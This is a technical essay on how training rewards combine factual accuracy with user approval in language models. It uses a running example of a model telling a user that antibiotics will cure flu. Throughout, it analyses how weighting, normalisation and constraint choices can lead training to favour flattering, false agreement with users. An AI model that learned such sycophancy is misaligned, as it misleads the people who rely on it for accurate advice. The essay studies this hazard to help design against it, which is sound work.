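The tactful correction scores highest under every rule, and the agreeing answer scores lowest. However, the product and the minimum both rank the vague answer above the blunt correction. Both rules treat accuracy and approval alike, so low approval reduces the reward as much as equally low accuracy would. If approval of the blunt correction fell to 0, that answer would earn the same reward as telling the user that antibiotics will work.

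The softened product avoids this by limiting how much low approval can reduce the reward. Its formula is accuracy × (1 − 0.5 × (1 − approval)), so complete disapproval only halves the reward. *SCOPE-RL* (2026) uses factors of this form to score the steps in a model's reasoning. It argues that one term can cancel another in a sum, while a single bad category can eliminate the reward in a pure product.

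These rules also require more of the scores than a sum does. Adding 1 to every approval score leaves the ranking under a weighted sum unchanged, but it changes the products for the blunt and vague answers to 1.3 and 0.85, which reverses their order. Scores from a Bradley-Terry reward model have no natural zero and can be negative, and two negative scores would multiply to a positive reward. The minimum makes sense only if 0.5 on one scale is as good as 0.5 on the other.

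### Good in every respect

*Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models* (Wang, Nagpal and colleagues, 2024) derives a rule for combining Bradley-Terry scores. The paper defines an answer as "good" in some respect if people would prefer it in that respect to a chosen reference answer. The probability that an answer is good is sigmoid(r − r_ref), where r is the answer's score and r_ref is the reference answer's score. Adding the same constant to both scores doesn't change this probability.

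Their aim is for the trained model to give each answer in proportion to its probability under the base model times the probability that it is good. Training multiplies the base probability by exp(β × reward), so with β = 1 the reward has to be the logarithm of the probability of being good. For two respects, the probability of being good in both is the product of the separate probabilities, provided the judgements are independent. The logarithm turns the product into a sum:

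reward = log sigmoid(r₁ − r₁,ref) + log sigmoid(r₂ − r₂,ref)

Suppose one answer has a 90% chance of being good in each of two respects, and another has a 45% chance in one and 99% in the other. Adding the raw Bradley-Terry scores produces an exact tie, because the second answer's high score in one respect makes up for its low score in the other. Under the log-sigmoid rule, the balanced answer has an 81% chance of being good in both respects and the other has about 45%, so training favours the balanced one by a factor of 1.8.

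The rule also gives little credit for improving an answer that is already good. If an answer's chance of beating the reference rises from 99% to 99.9%, the raw score multiplies its odds after training by 10, while the transformed score multiplies them by about 1.01. Applied to approval, the rule would add almost no reward for more flattery once users like an answer well enough.

If the flu scores are read as probabilities of being good, the log-sigmoid sum is the logarithm of the product, so the two rules rank the answers identically and best-of-N would choose the same one under either. The gaps between the rewards differ, however, so the penalised objective gives different policies. With β = 5 and equal starting probabilities, using the product as the reward gives the tactful correction 64% of the time and still gives the agreeing answer 3% of the time. Using its logarithm raises the tactful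 correction to 91% and removes the agreeing answer, since the logarithm of 0 is minus infinity. (A real sigmoid never quite reaches 0, so a little false agreement would remain.)

Wang and colleagues tested the rule on helpfulness and harmlessness. It did better than the best of nine weighted sums, both in best-of-N and in reinforcement learning. They counted an answer as a win only if it beat the base model's median on both qualities. That is a fair test of whether the rule does what they designed it to do, but a developer willing to trade one quality for the other would want a different test.

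The rule has no explicit weights, but the choice of reference answers has a similar effect. With an easy reference for approval, most answers soon count as good enough, so training concentrates on accuracy. A demanding reference shifts the focus toward approval. The independence assumption is plausible if a checker judges accuracy and a user judges approval. It is less plausible if the same annotator judges both, because an annotator fooled by a confident falsehood may give it high marks on each.

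### Gates and strict priority

A gate uses one score to decide whether the other counts. An early example comes from *Llama 2* (2023), the report on a family of models from Meta, which trained separate reward models for safety and helpfulness:

reward = safety score, if the prompt was tagged as risky or the safety score was below 0.15; otherwise, helpfulness score

Meta then rescaled the combined score before training. On Meta's test data, 89% of the answers below the threshold were unsafe, but only 55% of the unsafe answers fell below it. The tags on risky prompts provided a second safeguard.

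If accuracy replaces safety and approval replaces helpfulness, the vague flu answer wins. The agreeing answer's accuracy is below 0.15, so its reward is its accuracy score of 0. The other answers pass the threshold and get their approval scores, which are 0.7 for the vague answer and 0.6 for the tactful correction. Half-truths do well because accuracy above the threshold doesn't affect the reward. Raising the threshold to 0.8 gives the vague answer its accuracy score of 0.5, so the tactful correction wins, although the vague answer still beats the blunt correction. Tagging the prompt as factual gives both corrections a reward of 1, regardless of tact.

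Another kind of gate rewards the secondary quality only when the primary one is present. *Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization* (2026) compares several rewards for correct and fast programs, including some that give no credit for speed unless the program is strictly correct. Under one of them, a correct but slow program can score no higher than a broken one. A chat equivalent would use the approval score as the reward for answers with an accuracy of at least 0.8 and give the rest 0. An accurate answer that nobody liked would then score the same as a false one. Adding a fixed bonus of 1 for passing the accuracy threshold fixes this. The tactful correction then gets 1.6, the blunt one 1.3, and the vague and agreeing answers 0.

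Strict priority, also called lexicographic ordering, compares accuracy first and uses approval only to break ties. It ranks the flu answers in the order tactful, blunt, vague, agreeing. In *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025) study such orderings for use in safety, where one goal may have to come before all others. They note that even an infinitesimal gain in the first goal outweighs a large gain in the second. With a graded accuracy score, an answer scoring 0.981 would beat one scoring 0.980 no matter how much more people liked the second, even if the gap was just noise in the judge's scores.

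No single number can reproduce strict priority when both scores vary continuously, but a weighted sum can when accuracy comes in coarse steps. In the flu example, accuracy moves in steps of 0.5 and approval can differ by at most 1, so any positive w below 1/3 guarantees that approval only breaks ties. But when two answers are equally accurate, a small w only slightly favors the one with higher approval. At w = 0.1 and β = 5, the tactful correction is only 1.16 times as likely as the blunt one.

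### Constraints and the price they imply

A constrained rule sets a minimum for one score and maximises the other. If each answer must score at least 0.8 for accuracy, maximising approval selects the tactful correction, because the agreeing and vague answers fall below the minimum. If the minimum is 0.5, the vague answer also qualifies, and the rule selects it because its approval score is higher.

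*Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes Safe RLHF, which uses the best-known constraint in language-model training. The method trains one model to score helpfulness and another to score harm, then maximises average helpfulness while keeping average harm below a threshold. Some later variants replace the limit on average harm with a stricter condition, such as a guarantee that holds with high confidence.

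The equivalent for accuracy would be "average accuracy at least 0.8, then maximise average approval". Leaving aside the KL penalty, the best policy for the flu question gives the tactful correction 80% of the time and agrees falsely the other 20%. Its average accuracy is exactly 0.8, and its average approval is 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.66. Always giving the tactful correction would be more accurate, but average approval would be only 0.60. Mixing in vague answers instead of false ones would give an average approval of 0.64.

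The constraint implies a trade-off between accuracy and approval. Each extra percentage point of false agreement lowers average accuracy by 0.01 and raises average approval by 0.003, a rate of 0.3 units of approval per unit of accuracy. The weighted sum switches from the tactful correction to the agreeing answer at the same rate. The rates match because the usual algorithms for constraints maximise a weighted sum and adjust the weight until the average meets the threshold. *Preference Conditioned Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* describes one such method as "algebraically identical to linear scalarization with dynamically tuned weights".

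The developer chooses the accuracy threshold, and the available answers then determine the exchange rate between approval and accuracy. Without the tactful correction, the best way to reach an average accuracy of 0.8 is to give the blunt correction 60% of the time and the vague answer 40%. Moving from blunt to vague gains 0.4 of approval and loses 0.5 of accuracy, so the exchange rate rises to 0.8 units of approval per unit of accuracy. A developer who fixes w instead knows the exchange rate in advance but not how accurate the model will be.

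### Scoring each answer or scoring the average

Averages over many prompts hide more than averages over answers to one prompt. If a fifth of the prompts in a training set contain a false belief, a model that endorses every false belief but answers all the other prompts correctly still has an average accuracy of 0.8.

*Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (Peng, Guo and colleagues, 2024) calls the equivalent problem in safety training "safety compensation". In its example, two answers have harm scores of −10 and 5, where anything above 0 is unsafe. The average is −2.5, so the model passes although half its answers are unsafe. Peng, Guo and colleagues also started with a real model whose average was acceptable although nearly half its answers were unsafe. Further training under the average constraint didn't make it safer, because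 it already met the constraint.

Their alternative replaces each harm score with max(score, 0), so a very safe answer can't earn credit to offset an unsafe one. Training on that version reduced the number of unsafe answers. The same idea for accuracy would be to subtract a penalty proportional to how far each answer falls below 0.8. The agreeing answer falls short by 0.8 and the vague one by 0.3. Any penalty above 0.375 per unit of shortfall then gives the tactful correction the highest combined score.

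*Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) defends constraints on the average, arguing that enforcing them on every answer would mean optimising against the worst violation among all possible responses, which is brittle. This is a fair objection to requiring zero violations, since a single mistake by the judge could dominate training. It applies less to Peng and colleagues' penalty, which adds up violations rather than focusing on the worst one.

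*A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2021) explains that combining the scores before averaging leads to the same policy as averaging them first when the rule is linear, like the weighted sum, but that non-linear rules, like the product, can lead to very different policies. If the developer multiplies the scores before averaging, always giving the vague answer earns 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.35, while an even mix of agreeing and tactful answers earns 0 half the time and 0.6 the other half, for an average of 0.30. If the developer averages first, the mix has an accuracy of 0.5 and an approval of 0.75. Their product is 0.375, so the mix now scores higher than the vague answer, which still earns 0.35.

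The minimum rule's result depends even more on whether the rule is applied to each answer or to averages. Taking the minimum for each answer always favours the tactful correction. Taking the minimum of the two averages favours a policy that agrees falsely in about 31% of cases, because both its averages are 0.69, whereas always giving the tactful correction leaves average approval at 0.60. In *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, Skalse and Abate (2024) define strict priority, the minimum and the constraint as rules on averages, and prove that a single reward can't reproduce the resulting rankings of policies except in special cases.

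According to the 2014 survey, averaging first makes sense when the same person uses a policy many times and the results add up. Scoring each outcome first makes more sense when every case concerns a different person, as with patients who each get one course of treatment. For accuracy, a chat model's users are mostly in the second situation, since someone who takes useless antibiotics isn't compensated by the good advice other people received. For minor matters of tone, one person's good and bad experiences may balance out over a year, so averaging first is easier to defend.

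In a long conversation, the developer must also decide whether to score each message or the whole exchange. *It's a matter of timescale* (2026) recommends scoring each step when some combinations are dangerous or undesirable in themselves, and scoring the complete outcome when the outcome is what matters. If a model endorses the antibiotics in its first message and corrects itself in its fifth, the whole conversation might score quite well. That would be reasonable if the user reads to the end before acting, but not if the user has already gone to find antibiotics.

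## How much weight each signal really has

The combining rule and the value of w only partly determine how much accuracy and approval each shape the trained model. A signal's effective weight is its actual influence on training, which can be far from its stated weight. Annotators do some of the weighing when they choose between answers, before any developer sets w. Training then changes the balance again, depending on the sampled answers, the algorithm and the prompts.

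### Weights that annotators apply

An annotator who picks the better of two answers decides how much a false claim matters compared with a clumsy sentence. A reward model fitted to such choices reproduces those decisions, even though nobody has stated them as numbers. Suppose annotators prefer the tactful flu correction to both the blunt one and the agreeing answer, 73% of the time in each case. Under the Bradley-Terry model, this means the tactful answer's hidden strength is about 1 higher than that of each alternative. If strength is a × accuracy + b × approval, the first comparison gives 0.3b = 1 and the second gives a − 0.3b = 1. So a is 2, b is about 3.3, and the annotators have in effect set w, approval's share b/(a + b), to about 0.63.

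Written instructions can shift this implicit weight. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how about 40 contractors ranked answers for InstructGPT. When labelling the training data, the contractors put helpfulness to the user above truthfulness and harmlessness. For the final evaluations, OpenAI told them to put truthfulness and harmlessness first, "since this is what we really care about", so it trained the model on one weighting and tested it on another. The paper says that a different priority in training would have required difficult design decisions, which it left to future work.

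The evaluation instructions told contractors to favour the more truthful answer in most cases, but to favour the more helpful one if it was much more helpful, only slightly less truthful or harmless, and not about a high-stakes matter such as medical or legal advice. No single w reproduces these instructions either, because how much truthfulness contractors could give up for helpfulness depends on the topic.

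Putting helpfulness first did not make InstructGPT less truthful than its predecessor, GPT-3. On tasks such as summarising a given text, it made up information 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. This is plausible because a summary with invented facts isn't much help. But we can't tell from this comparison how truthful the model would have been if the contractors had put truth first in training as well.

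### Separate scores with published weights

A ranking doesn't record why one answer won, so a developer who later wants more weight on truth has nothing to adjust. One response is to collect a separate rating for each quality. Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *HelpSteer2*, a dataset from the chip company Nvidia, had at least three annotators rate each of about 21,000 answers from 0 to 4 on helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. Their reward model outputs five numbers, and they combined three of them for training:

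goodness = 0.65 × helpfulness + 0.8 × correctness + 0.45 × coherence

The team chose these weights by searching for the values that best separated the better answer from the worse one in RewardBench, a benchmark of answer pairs whose winners are already known. The 0.8 therefore shows how useful the correctness score is for predicting the benchmark's labels, not how much the team thought truth should count. Different pairs could have produced a different number.

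The separate scores also overlap. The guidelines define helpfulness as an overall quality rating, so annotators already weigh truth against manner when they score it. Across the dataset, helpfulness has a correlation of 0.94 with correctness. Most of the weight on helpfulness is therefore extra weight on correctness, at least as these annotators judged it. The overlap with actual correctness would be smaller on questions where annotators miss errors or like answers that contain them.

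Fixed weights also don't change with the question. Wang, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts*, built a reward model called ArmoRM that scores answers on 19 objectives and sets the weights separately for each prompt. A small network takes the prompt and outputs 19 non-negative weights that add up to 1. Safety can then count heavily for a dangerous request and hardly at all for a maths problem. Most of the 19 scores rose with an answer's length, and any non-negative weighting would have had the same bias. The researchers therefore subtracted a multiple of the verbosity score from each of the other scores, choosing the multiple so that the adjusted score had zero correlation with verbosity on a reference dataset.

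ArmoRM scored 89.0 on RewardBench, compared with 83.6 for an ordinary Bradley-Terry model of the same size. Weights that vary by prompt also fit the view that accuracy and approval are two measurements. However, the researchers trained the weighting network to predict which answer people had preferred. If people tend to prefer agreeable errors on some kind of prompt, the network will learn to give truthfulness little weight on those prompts.

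### Spread and correlation

During training, a signal can affect an update only if its scores differ between the sampled answers. Its influence is roughly its weight times the standard deviation of those scores. Suppose approval has a weight w of 0.2 and accuracy has a weight of 0.8. If a checker passes half the answers, accuracy has a standard deviation of 0.5 and an influence of 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4. If approval comes from a Bradley-Terry reward model whose scores have a standard deviation of 3, its influence is 0.2 × 3 = 0.6. Approval then has more influence than accuracy, although its weight is only a quarter as large.

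*MO-GRPO* (Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues, 2025) proves that under GRPO the advantage correlates more strongly with the reward components that vary more. Its example uses two rewards with variances of 1 and 5. If two such rewards are independent and equally weighted, their sum has a correlation of 0.41 with the first and 0.91 with the second.

The HelpSteer2 weights show the same effect. Coherence has 24% of the total stated weight, but nearly all the answers in the dataset were coherent, so its ratings have about half the spread of the ratings for the other two attributes. Multiplying each weight by the spread of the annotators' ratings for that attribute reduces coherence's share to about 14%.

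A signal's spread can also change even when w stays the same. When the model in the first example improves until the checker passes 95% of its answers, accuracy's spread drops to 0.22 and its contribution to 0.17. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves that a policy learns slowly from even a perfectly accurate reward model if the scores vary little across the policy's answers, and that the same reward model's scores can vary a lot for one policy and little for another. Retraining the approval model on comparisons where annotators agree more consistently may also raise approval's effective weight by accident, because its scores will then be further apart. Adding another signal dilutes the existing ones, and OpenAI reported in 2025 that new signals had weakened its primary one.

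Correlation between the signals matters too. Olaleye, Meribe and Adepoju (2026), in *Whitened Advantage Summation Policy Optimization*, give the formula for signals that have been rescaled to a spread of 1. With two signals whose correlation is ρ, it becomes

covariance of the weighted sum with accuracy = (1 − w) + ρw

In the ideal solution from the first section, a small increase in β changes average accuracy in proportion to the covariance between accuracy and the reward. With w = 0.7, this covariance depends heavily on ρ. On prompts where people mostly like correct answers, ρ might be 0.5, so the covariance is 0.3 + 0.35 = 0.65 and training raises accuracy quickly. On prompts that contain a false belief, ρ might be −0.5. The covariance is then 0.3 − 0.35 = −0.05, so training lowers accuracy even though accuracy has 30% of the weight.

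### When all the sampled answers are equally accurate

Group normalisation can remove the stated weight altogether. Suppose every sampled answer to a prompt has the same accuracy score, a. The reward for answer i is

rᵢ = (1 − w)a + wpᵢ

where pᵢ is its approval score. The group's mean reward is (1 − w)a + w × (mean approval), so subtracting it removes the accuracy term and leaves w × (pᵢ − mean approval). The standard deviation of the rewards is w × (standard deviation of approval). Dividing one by the other cancels w:

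advantage of answer i = (pᵢ − mean approval) / standard deviation of approval

Approval now determines the whole update, whether w is 0.5 or 0.01 and whether the answers are all right or all wrong. The table shows the calculation for four answers with w = 0.01, and also includes a mixed group in which the two answers with the highest approval are wrong.

| Approval | Reward, all wrong | Reward, all right | Advantage in either case | Reward, first two wrong | Advantage in the mixed group |
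|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.009 | 0.999 | +1.34 | 0.009 | −1.00 |
| 0.8 | 0.008 | 0.998 | +0.45 | 0.008 | −1.00 |
| 0.7 | 0.007 | 0.997 | −0.45 | 0.997 | +1.00 |
| 0.6 | 0.006 | 0.996 | −1.34 | 0.996 | +1.00 |

In the mixed group, approval has almost no effect, as a developer who chose w = 0.01 would expect. In the other two groups, it produces advantages as large as those accuracy produces in the mixed group. This may be welcome when all four answers are right, because approval then only affects which correct answer is favored, much as it would under strict priority, but when all four are wrong, training makes the wrong answer with the highest approval more likely.

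Such groups are common at both ends of the difficulty range. If a model answers a question correctly half the time and the algorithm samples eight answers, all eight will be right or all eight wrong less than 1% of the time. This rises to 43% at a success rate of 90%, and to 66% at 95%. The same figures apply to questions that the model gets wrong 90% or 95% of the time, which would include questions about misconceptions it shares with its users. Exact ties are rarer with a graded accuracy score, but approval still dominates whenever the accuracy scores are close together.

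*Self-Improvement with Auxiliary Rewards* (2026) derives this cancellation for a method that trains a model on its own majority answers. The main reward depends on whether an answer agrees with the majority, and a small auxiliary reward is weighted by a coefficient λ. When every answer agrees, λ approximately cancels and the auxiliary reward produces advantages with a spread of about 1. Without the auxiliary reward, such a group would produce no update. The paper also notes that the shared answer may be incorrect. The cancellation is only approximate because implementations add a tiny constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero, which matters only if the weighted differences are also tiny.

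A simple remedy is to subtract the mean without dividing by the standard deviation. In the table's all-wrong group, the top advantage would then be 0.0015 instead of 1.34, in proportion to the stated weight. *Learning When to Think* (2026) does this when training a model to choose how long to reason. Longer correct answers scored slightly lower than shorter ones, and whenever every answer was correct, dividing would have turned these small differences into full-sized advantages.

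### Normalising each signal before adding

GRPO adds the rewards first and normalises the total. *GDPO*, a January paper from Nvidia (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026), instead normalises each reward within the group, adds the results using the stated weights, and then normalises the sum across the whole training batch.

Liu and colleagues' main example has two rewards, each 0 or 1, and two sampled answers. Suppose the first answer earns neither reward. If the second earns one of them, GRPO gives the answers advantages of −0.71 and +0.71. (These would be −1 and +1 under the formula used so far, but Liu and colleagues use the standard deviation that divides by one less than the group size.) If the second answer earns both rewards, GRPO gives the same advantages, because the difference in total reward and the standard deviation both double. GDPO gives ±0.71 in the first case and ±1.41 in the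 second, so it reinforces an answer more strongly when it earns both rewards.

GDPO also largely prevents w from cancelling out. In a group of equally wrong answers, the accuracy part is zero and the approval part is w times its normalised value, so the table's top advantage becomes 0.01 × 1.34, or about 0.013. The final normalisation rescales all prompts together, so that advantage stays small relative to those from mixed groups. If nearly every group in the batch were unanimous, though, it would enlarge the approval advantages again. GDPO also magnifies trivial differences, even pure noise. Approval scores of 0.753, 0.752, 0.751 and 0.750 get the same normalised values as 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6.

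In tool calling, a model must call outside software with the right arguments in the right format. A 1.5-billion-parameter model trained with GDPO averaged 32.8% accuracy on this task, compared with 30.2% with GRPO, and its rate of correct formatting was 80.7%, compared with 76.3%. The simple remedy, GRPO without the division, did worse than both, reaching 29.3% accuracy and never learning the format.

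Maths provided a sharper conflict, because one reward was for a correct answer and the other for staying within 4,000 tokens (word fragments). The table gives results on AIME, a difficult high-school competition, for a 7-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1:

| Training | Correct | Over the length limit |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55.4% | 85.6% |
| GRPO | 50.2% | 2.1% |
| GDPO | 53.1% | 0.2% |
| GRPO, length rewarded only if correct | 53.3% | 29.2% |
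| GDPO, length rewarded only if correct | 57.7% | 12.3% |

With a plain sum, both methods made the model less accurate than it was before training. Being brief is easier to learn than solving competition problems, and the model reached a full length score within about 100 steps while its accuracy dipped. When Liu and colleagues lowered the weight on length from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5, the share of over-long AIME answers changed by at most 1.3 percentage points. Only a cut to 0.25 had a clear effect. Giving the length reward only for correct answers, a gate like those in the previous section, worked better and made the effects of adjusting the weight more predictable. A developer whose model is learning to please users faster than it learns medicine may likewise get little from a modest cut in w.

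The test closest to weighing accuracy against approval comes from image captioning. In the Apple paper *BalCapRL*, Ye, Saveris and colleagues (2026) rewarded captions for the share of their claims that were correct and useful, for covering what a reference caption mentioned, and for clear, fluent language. With equal weights on the three rewards, a 3-billion-parameter model's score on DCScore, which measures correctness and completeness, rose from 43.3 to 52.0 when each reward was normalised separately, but fell to 38.0 when their sum was normalised.

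The same experiments show a trade-off between substance and style. Without the language reward, DCScore rose slightly further, to 53.4, but the score on CapArena, which compares captions in pairs by preference, fell from −12.0 to −51.0. Without the correctness reward, DCScore fell to 41.2 and the CapArena score barely changed. However, the language score came from a model that judged clarity, fluency and coherence, and nobody wanted a particular caption to be true. The experiment therefore couldn't show whether separate normalisation helps when a signal favours errors people want to believe.

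### Correcting for overlap and for signals already learned

GDPO gives each signal the same spread but doesn't remove the correlations between signals. In November 2026, Olaleye and colleagues published a method meant to remove those too. It transforms the normalised signals into uncorrelated components, each as close as possible to one original signal, and applies the stated weights to the components, so variation that two signals share no longer counts twice.

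Whether that is an improvement depends on what the developer means by w. If w sets the rate at which raw accuracy is traded against raw approval, correlation needs no correction. The method suits a developer who thinks a signal with a weight of 0.3 should not gain influence because it is correlated with another signal.

The results are mixed. On tool calling, the weighted training reward was 3.8% higher than GDPO's with three rewards and 3.9% higher with four. With two rewards, it was 1.5% lower. On prompts held out of training, accuracy with three rewards was 0.438 against GDPO's 0.446 (not a significant difference), and with four it was about 0.03 lower than GDPO's. The method also normalises across the batch, whereas GDPO normalises within each prompt, and the researchers did not test the two changes separately in the runs that showed gains.

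The method can even reverse a signal. With two weights a and b, training works against the signal with the smaller weight once the correlation between the signals exceeds 2ab/(a² + b²). In a maths experiment with weights of 1 for accuracy and 0.3 for format, the threshold was 0.55 and the real correlation was about 0.98 early on. The format reward fell from 0.67 to 0.13 while accuracy kept rising. For accuracy and approval at w = 0.2, the threshold would be 0.47, so the method would penalise approval in any dataset where their correlation is higher. The correlation is also an average over many prompts, so in a batch where people mostly like correct answers, a positive overall correlation would hide the prompts where the two signals conflict.

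Stage-aware weighting deals with signals that a model learns at different speeds. *SAW* (He, Bi and colleagues, June 2026) points out that once a model has nearly mastered one reward, the remaining differences in it are mostly noise. Under GRPO that noise can cancel a small but real difference in another reward, and under GDPO it is scaled up to about the size of a real signal. In one example, fluctuations of 0.05 in a mastered reward become ±1.41 after normalisation, close to the genuine signal's 1.73, and the wrong answer ranks first. *SAW* therefore sets each weight in proportion to the signal's coefficient of variation (its standard deviation divided by its mean) and recalculates it for every batch.

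The gains were small but fairly consistent. Adding the method to GRPO raised a 1.5-billion-parameter model's tool-calling accuracy from 32.6% to 33.5%, and adding it to GDPO raised accuracy from 33.8% to 34.0%. For summaries of Reddit posts, the combined score for quality and conciseness rose from 18.2 to 18.8 out of 20 with GRPO and from 18.8 to 19.1 with GDPO. The method added less than 3% to computing time.

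For accuracy and approval, however, the method could shift weight in the wrong direction. Suppose approval has a mean of 0.6 and a standard deviation of 0.2 throughout. When a checker passes half the answers, accuracy's coefficient of variation is 1 and approval's is 0.33, so approval gets 25% of the weight. When the checker passes 95%, accuracy's coefficient falls to 0.23 and approval's share rises to 59%. Training therefore focuses more on approval as the model becomes more accurate, even though users may be unable to spot the remaining 5% of errors. He and colleagues allow a developer to multiply in fixed priority weights, which would reduce the shift but not stop it. With GRPO, their method also doesn't fix the cancellation in unanimous groups, because the division still comes last.

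These papers used rewards for correctness, format, length, structure, quality and conciseness. None tested accuracy against users' approval. Length competes with correctness, but a length limit never favors a false answer over a true one of the same length.

### Prompt mix and scoring errors

The weight w applies only to prompts that have both signals, even when it is perfectly calibrated. Suppose a fifth of the training prompts have checkable answers and use w = 0.3, while the rest use approval alone. If each signal has a spread of 1, accuracy's average weight across training is 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.14, and approval's is 0.86. Adding more open-ended conversations would lower accuracy's share further, even if the formula stayed the same.

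The HelpSteer2 experiments suggest how much the choice of prompts might matter. Wang, Dong and colleagues trained a model with PPO on the goodness score, which weights correctness heavily. The model's score on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, fell from 0.603 to 0.563. They suspected that the training prompts contained too few multiple-choice questions, the format TruthfulQA uses. Another model, trained with direct preference optimisation on the human ratings and then on pairs chosen by the same goodness score, reached 0.633. The two runs differed in algorithm as well as prompts, so the comparison can't isolate the cause, but it shows that the published weights alone did not determine truthfulness.

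Scoring errors also shift the balance. If a checker gives the wrong verdict on a random 20% of answers, a right answer scores 0.8 on average and a wrong one 0.2. The average gap shrinks from 1 to 0.6, while the approval scores keep their full range. With a stated w of 0.3, accuracy's effective weight falls from 0.7 to 0.42, and approval's share of the total rises from 30% to about 42%. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) analyses a similar case in code generation, where noise rescales the reward for passing tests but not the fixed 0.25 penalty for missing code. When noise shrinks the test reward, the penalty counts for more relative to the tests.

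Random errors by a fact-checking judge weaken the accuracy signal evenly across questions, but a judge that mostly misses subtle errors weakens it most on questions where users are also least likely to notice a mistake. On those questions, true and false answers get nearly the same accuracy score, so user approval determines which gets the higher reward.

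## Principled arguments for a single reward

A developer can choose a combining rule and measure how much each signal counts in practice, yet still have no reason to prefer one weight to another. Three arguments might supply one. The first derives the weighted sum from conditions on rational choice. The second treats accuracy and approval as evidence about a single hidden quality. The third interprets the weight as the rate at which approval falls as a limit on false answers is tightened.

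### Axioms for a rational ranking

A policy gives each answer with some probability, so choosing between policies means choosing between lotteries. In 1947 John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed that a ranking of lotteries obeys four axioms exactly when each outcome can be assigned a number, its utility, so that the better lottery always has the higher average utility. The utilities are unique apart from the choice of zero and unit. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) applies the axioms to learning agents and discusses the objections to them.

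Completeness requires that, for every pair of lotteries, one is better or they are equally good. Suppose a user shares a first novel, and the model can reply with a frank assessment or an encouraging one. A developer may find neither better. If the two were equally good, a small improvement to the frank reply, such as a clearer opening sentence, would make it better than the encouraging one, but often it doesn't. The philosopher Joseph Raz took this pattern as the mark of incommensurability, in which neither option is better and the two aren't equal. The philosopher Ruth Chang argues that such options are still comparable because they are "on a par", a fourth relation besides better, worse and equal. On either account, a single score misrepresents the pair, because it must rank one reply higher or rate them equal.

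Training forces a choice here, because the model will give frank and encouraging replies in some proportion whatever the developer thinks, but that doesn't show that a correct ranking existed beforehand. Bowling and colleagues point to versions of the theory that drop completeness. A developer could, for instance, accept a range of weights and rank two answers only when every weight in the range puts them in the same order. This would often be enough, as with the four flu answers, which have the same order for every w from 0.1 to 0.5 (tactful, blunt, vague, agreeing).

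Transitivity means that if A is at least as good as B, and B at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C. Few people dispute this for one person's goals, but majority preferences can violate it. If three annotators rank three answers XYZ, YZX and ZXY, two of them prefer X to Y, two prefer Y to Z, and two prefer Z to X. A Bradley-Terry model fitted to those choices gives all three answers the same score. Bowling and colleagues respond to a related worry, that people choose irrationally, by distinguishing the goals people express from how they behave in pursuing them. This distinction helps less with approval signals, because those signals are records of behaviour.

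Under the independence axiom, if A is better than B, then a 20% chance of A is better than a 20% chance of B, provided the other 80% is the same in both cases. One objection is that people can rely on a reference book only if it is nearly always right. If chat models are similar, dropping from 100% true answers to 99% may do more damage than dropping from 51% to 50%, yet independence implies that the two drops are equally bad. A defender can count users' trust as part of the outcome. The axioms then apply to whole histories of use, but a score for one answer no longer captures everything that matters.

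Under continuity, if A is better than B and B is better than C, some lottery between A and C is exactly as good as B. For the flu question, let A be the tactful correction, B the blunt one and C the false agreement. Continuity then implies that a developer would give up a certain blunt correction for some chance of false agreement, perhaps a tiny one, and tact the rest of the time. Anyone who thinks that no gain in tact can justify risking false agreement will deny this.

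### Honesty as a constraint with no price

The view that no amount of approval can make up for a lie is mathematically coherent. In 1954 Melvin Hausner proved that a ranking that obeys the other three axioms without continuity still has utilities, but each one is a list of numbers compared in order of priority. Shakerinava and colleagues add an axiom called Safety First, under which any chance of one terrible outcome, such as a lie, makes a lottery worse than every lottery without it. Lotteries can then be ranked by just two numbers, first the probability of avoiding the terrible outcome and then the average utility given that it doesn't happen.

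AI companies' published principles come close to this view but do not fully adopt it. Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for its Claude models does not list honesty as a hard constraint, but describes it as close to one and rules out even white lies. In October 2026, OpenAI revised its Model Spec, the public description of how its models should behave. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that the guidance is now organised around five values. One of these is honesty and transparency, which according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) means being truthful about what the model knows, does and is uncertain about. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, comments that the five values often conflict, so the Spec is necessarily about trade-offs.

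Neither company's principles specify a reward. A value that is "close to" a hard constraint can still be traded away for a very large gain in something else, which is compatible with continuity and a small w.

The view that no amount of approval can make up for a falsehood also fits lying much better than inaccuracy. Almost any informative answer has some chance of being wrong, so if no amount of approval could make up for inaccuracy, the best policy would assert nothing. A lie is an assertion that the speaker believes to be false, but an accuracy signal gives a lie and an honest mistake the same score. Someone who holds this view about lying would therefore need a signal for whether the model contradicts its own information. Putting an enormous weight on accuracy would be a poor substitute.

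Under strict priority, the second number will also hardly ever matter in practice, because it only breaks ties between policies with exactly the same chance of a lie. Such ties are rare because a language model gives nearly every possible answer some probability. Shakerinava and colleagues accept that strict priority is appropriate only for goals that cannot be traded off, and that such cases may be less common in practice.

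### Harsanyi's theorem

The four axioms imply that a single number exists, but they leave open how it relates to accuracy and approval. In 1955 the economist John Harsanyi supplied the missing step while considering how a society should rank options, given the rankings of its members. Pitis (2023), in *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards*, applies the theorem to an artificial agent with several objectives. Each component's ranking must obey the von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms, and so must the overall ranking. The remaining premise is Pareto indifference: if every component is indifferent between two lotteries, the overall ranking is indifferent as well. It follows that

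overall utility = c + a × (accuracy utility) + b × (approval utility)

for some constants a, b and c. When a and b are positive, w is again b/(a + b).

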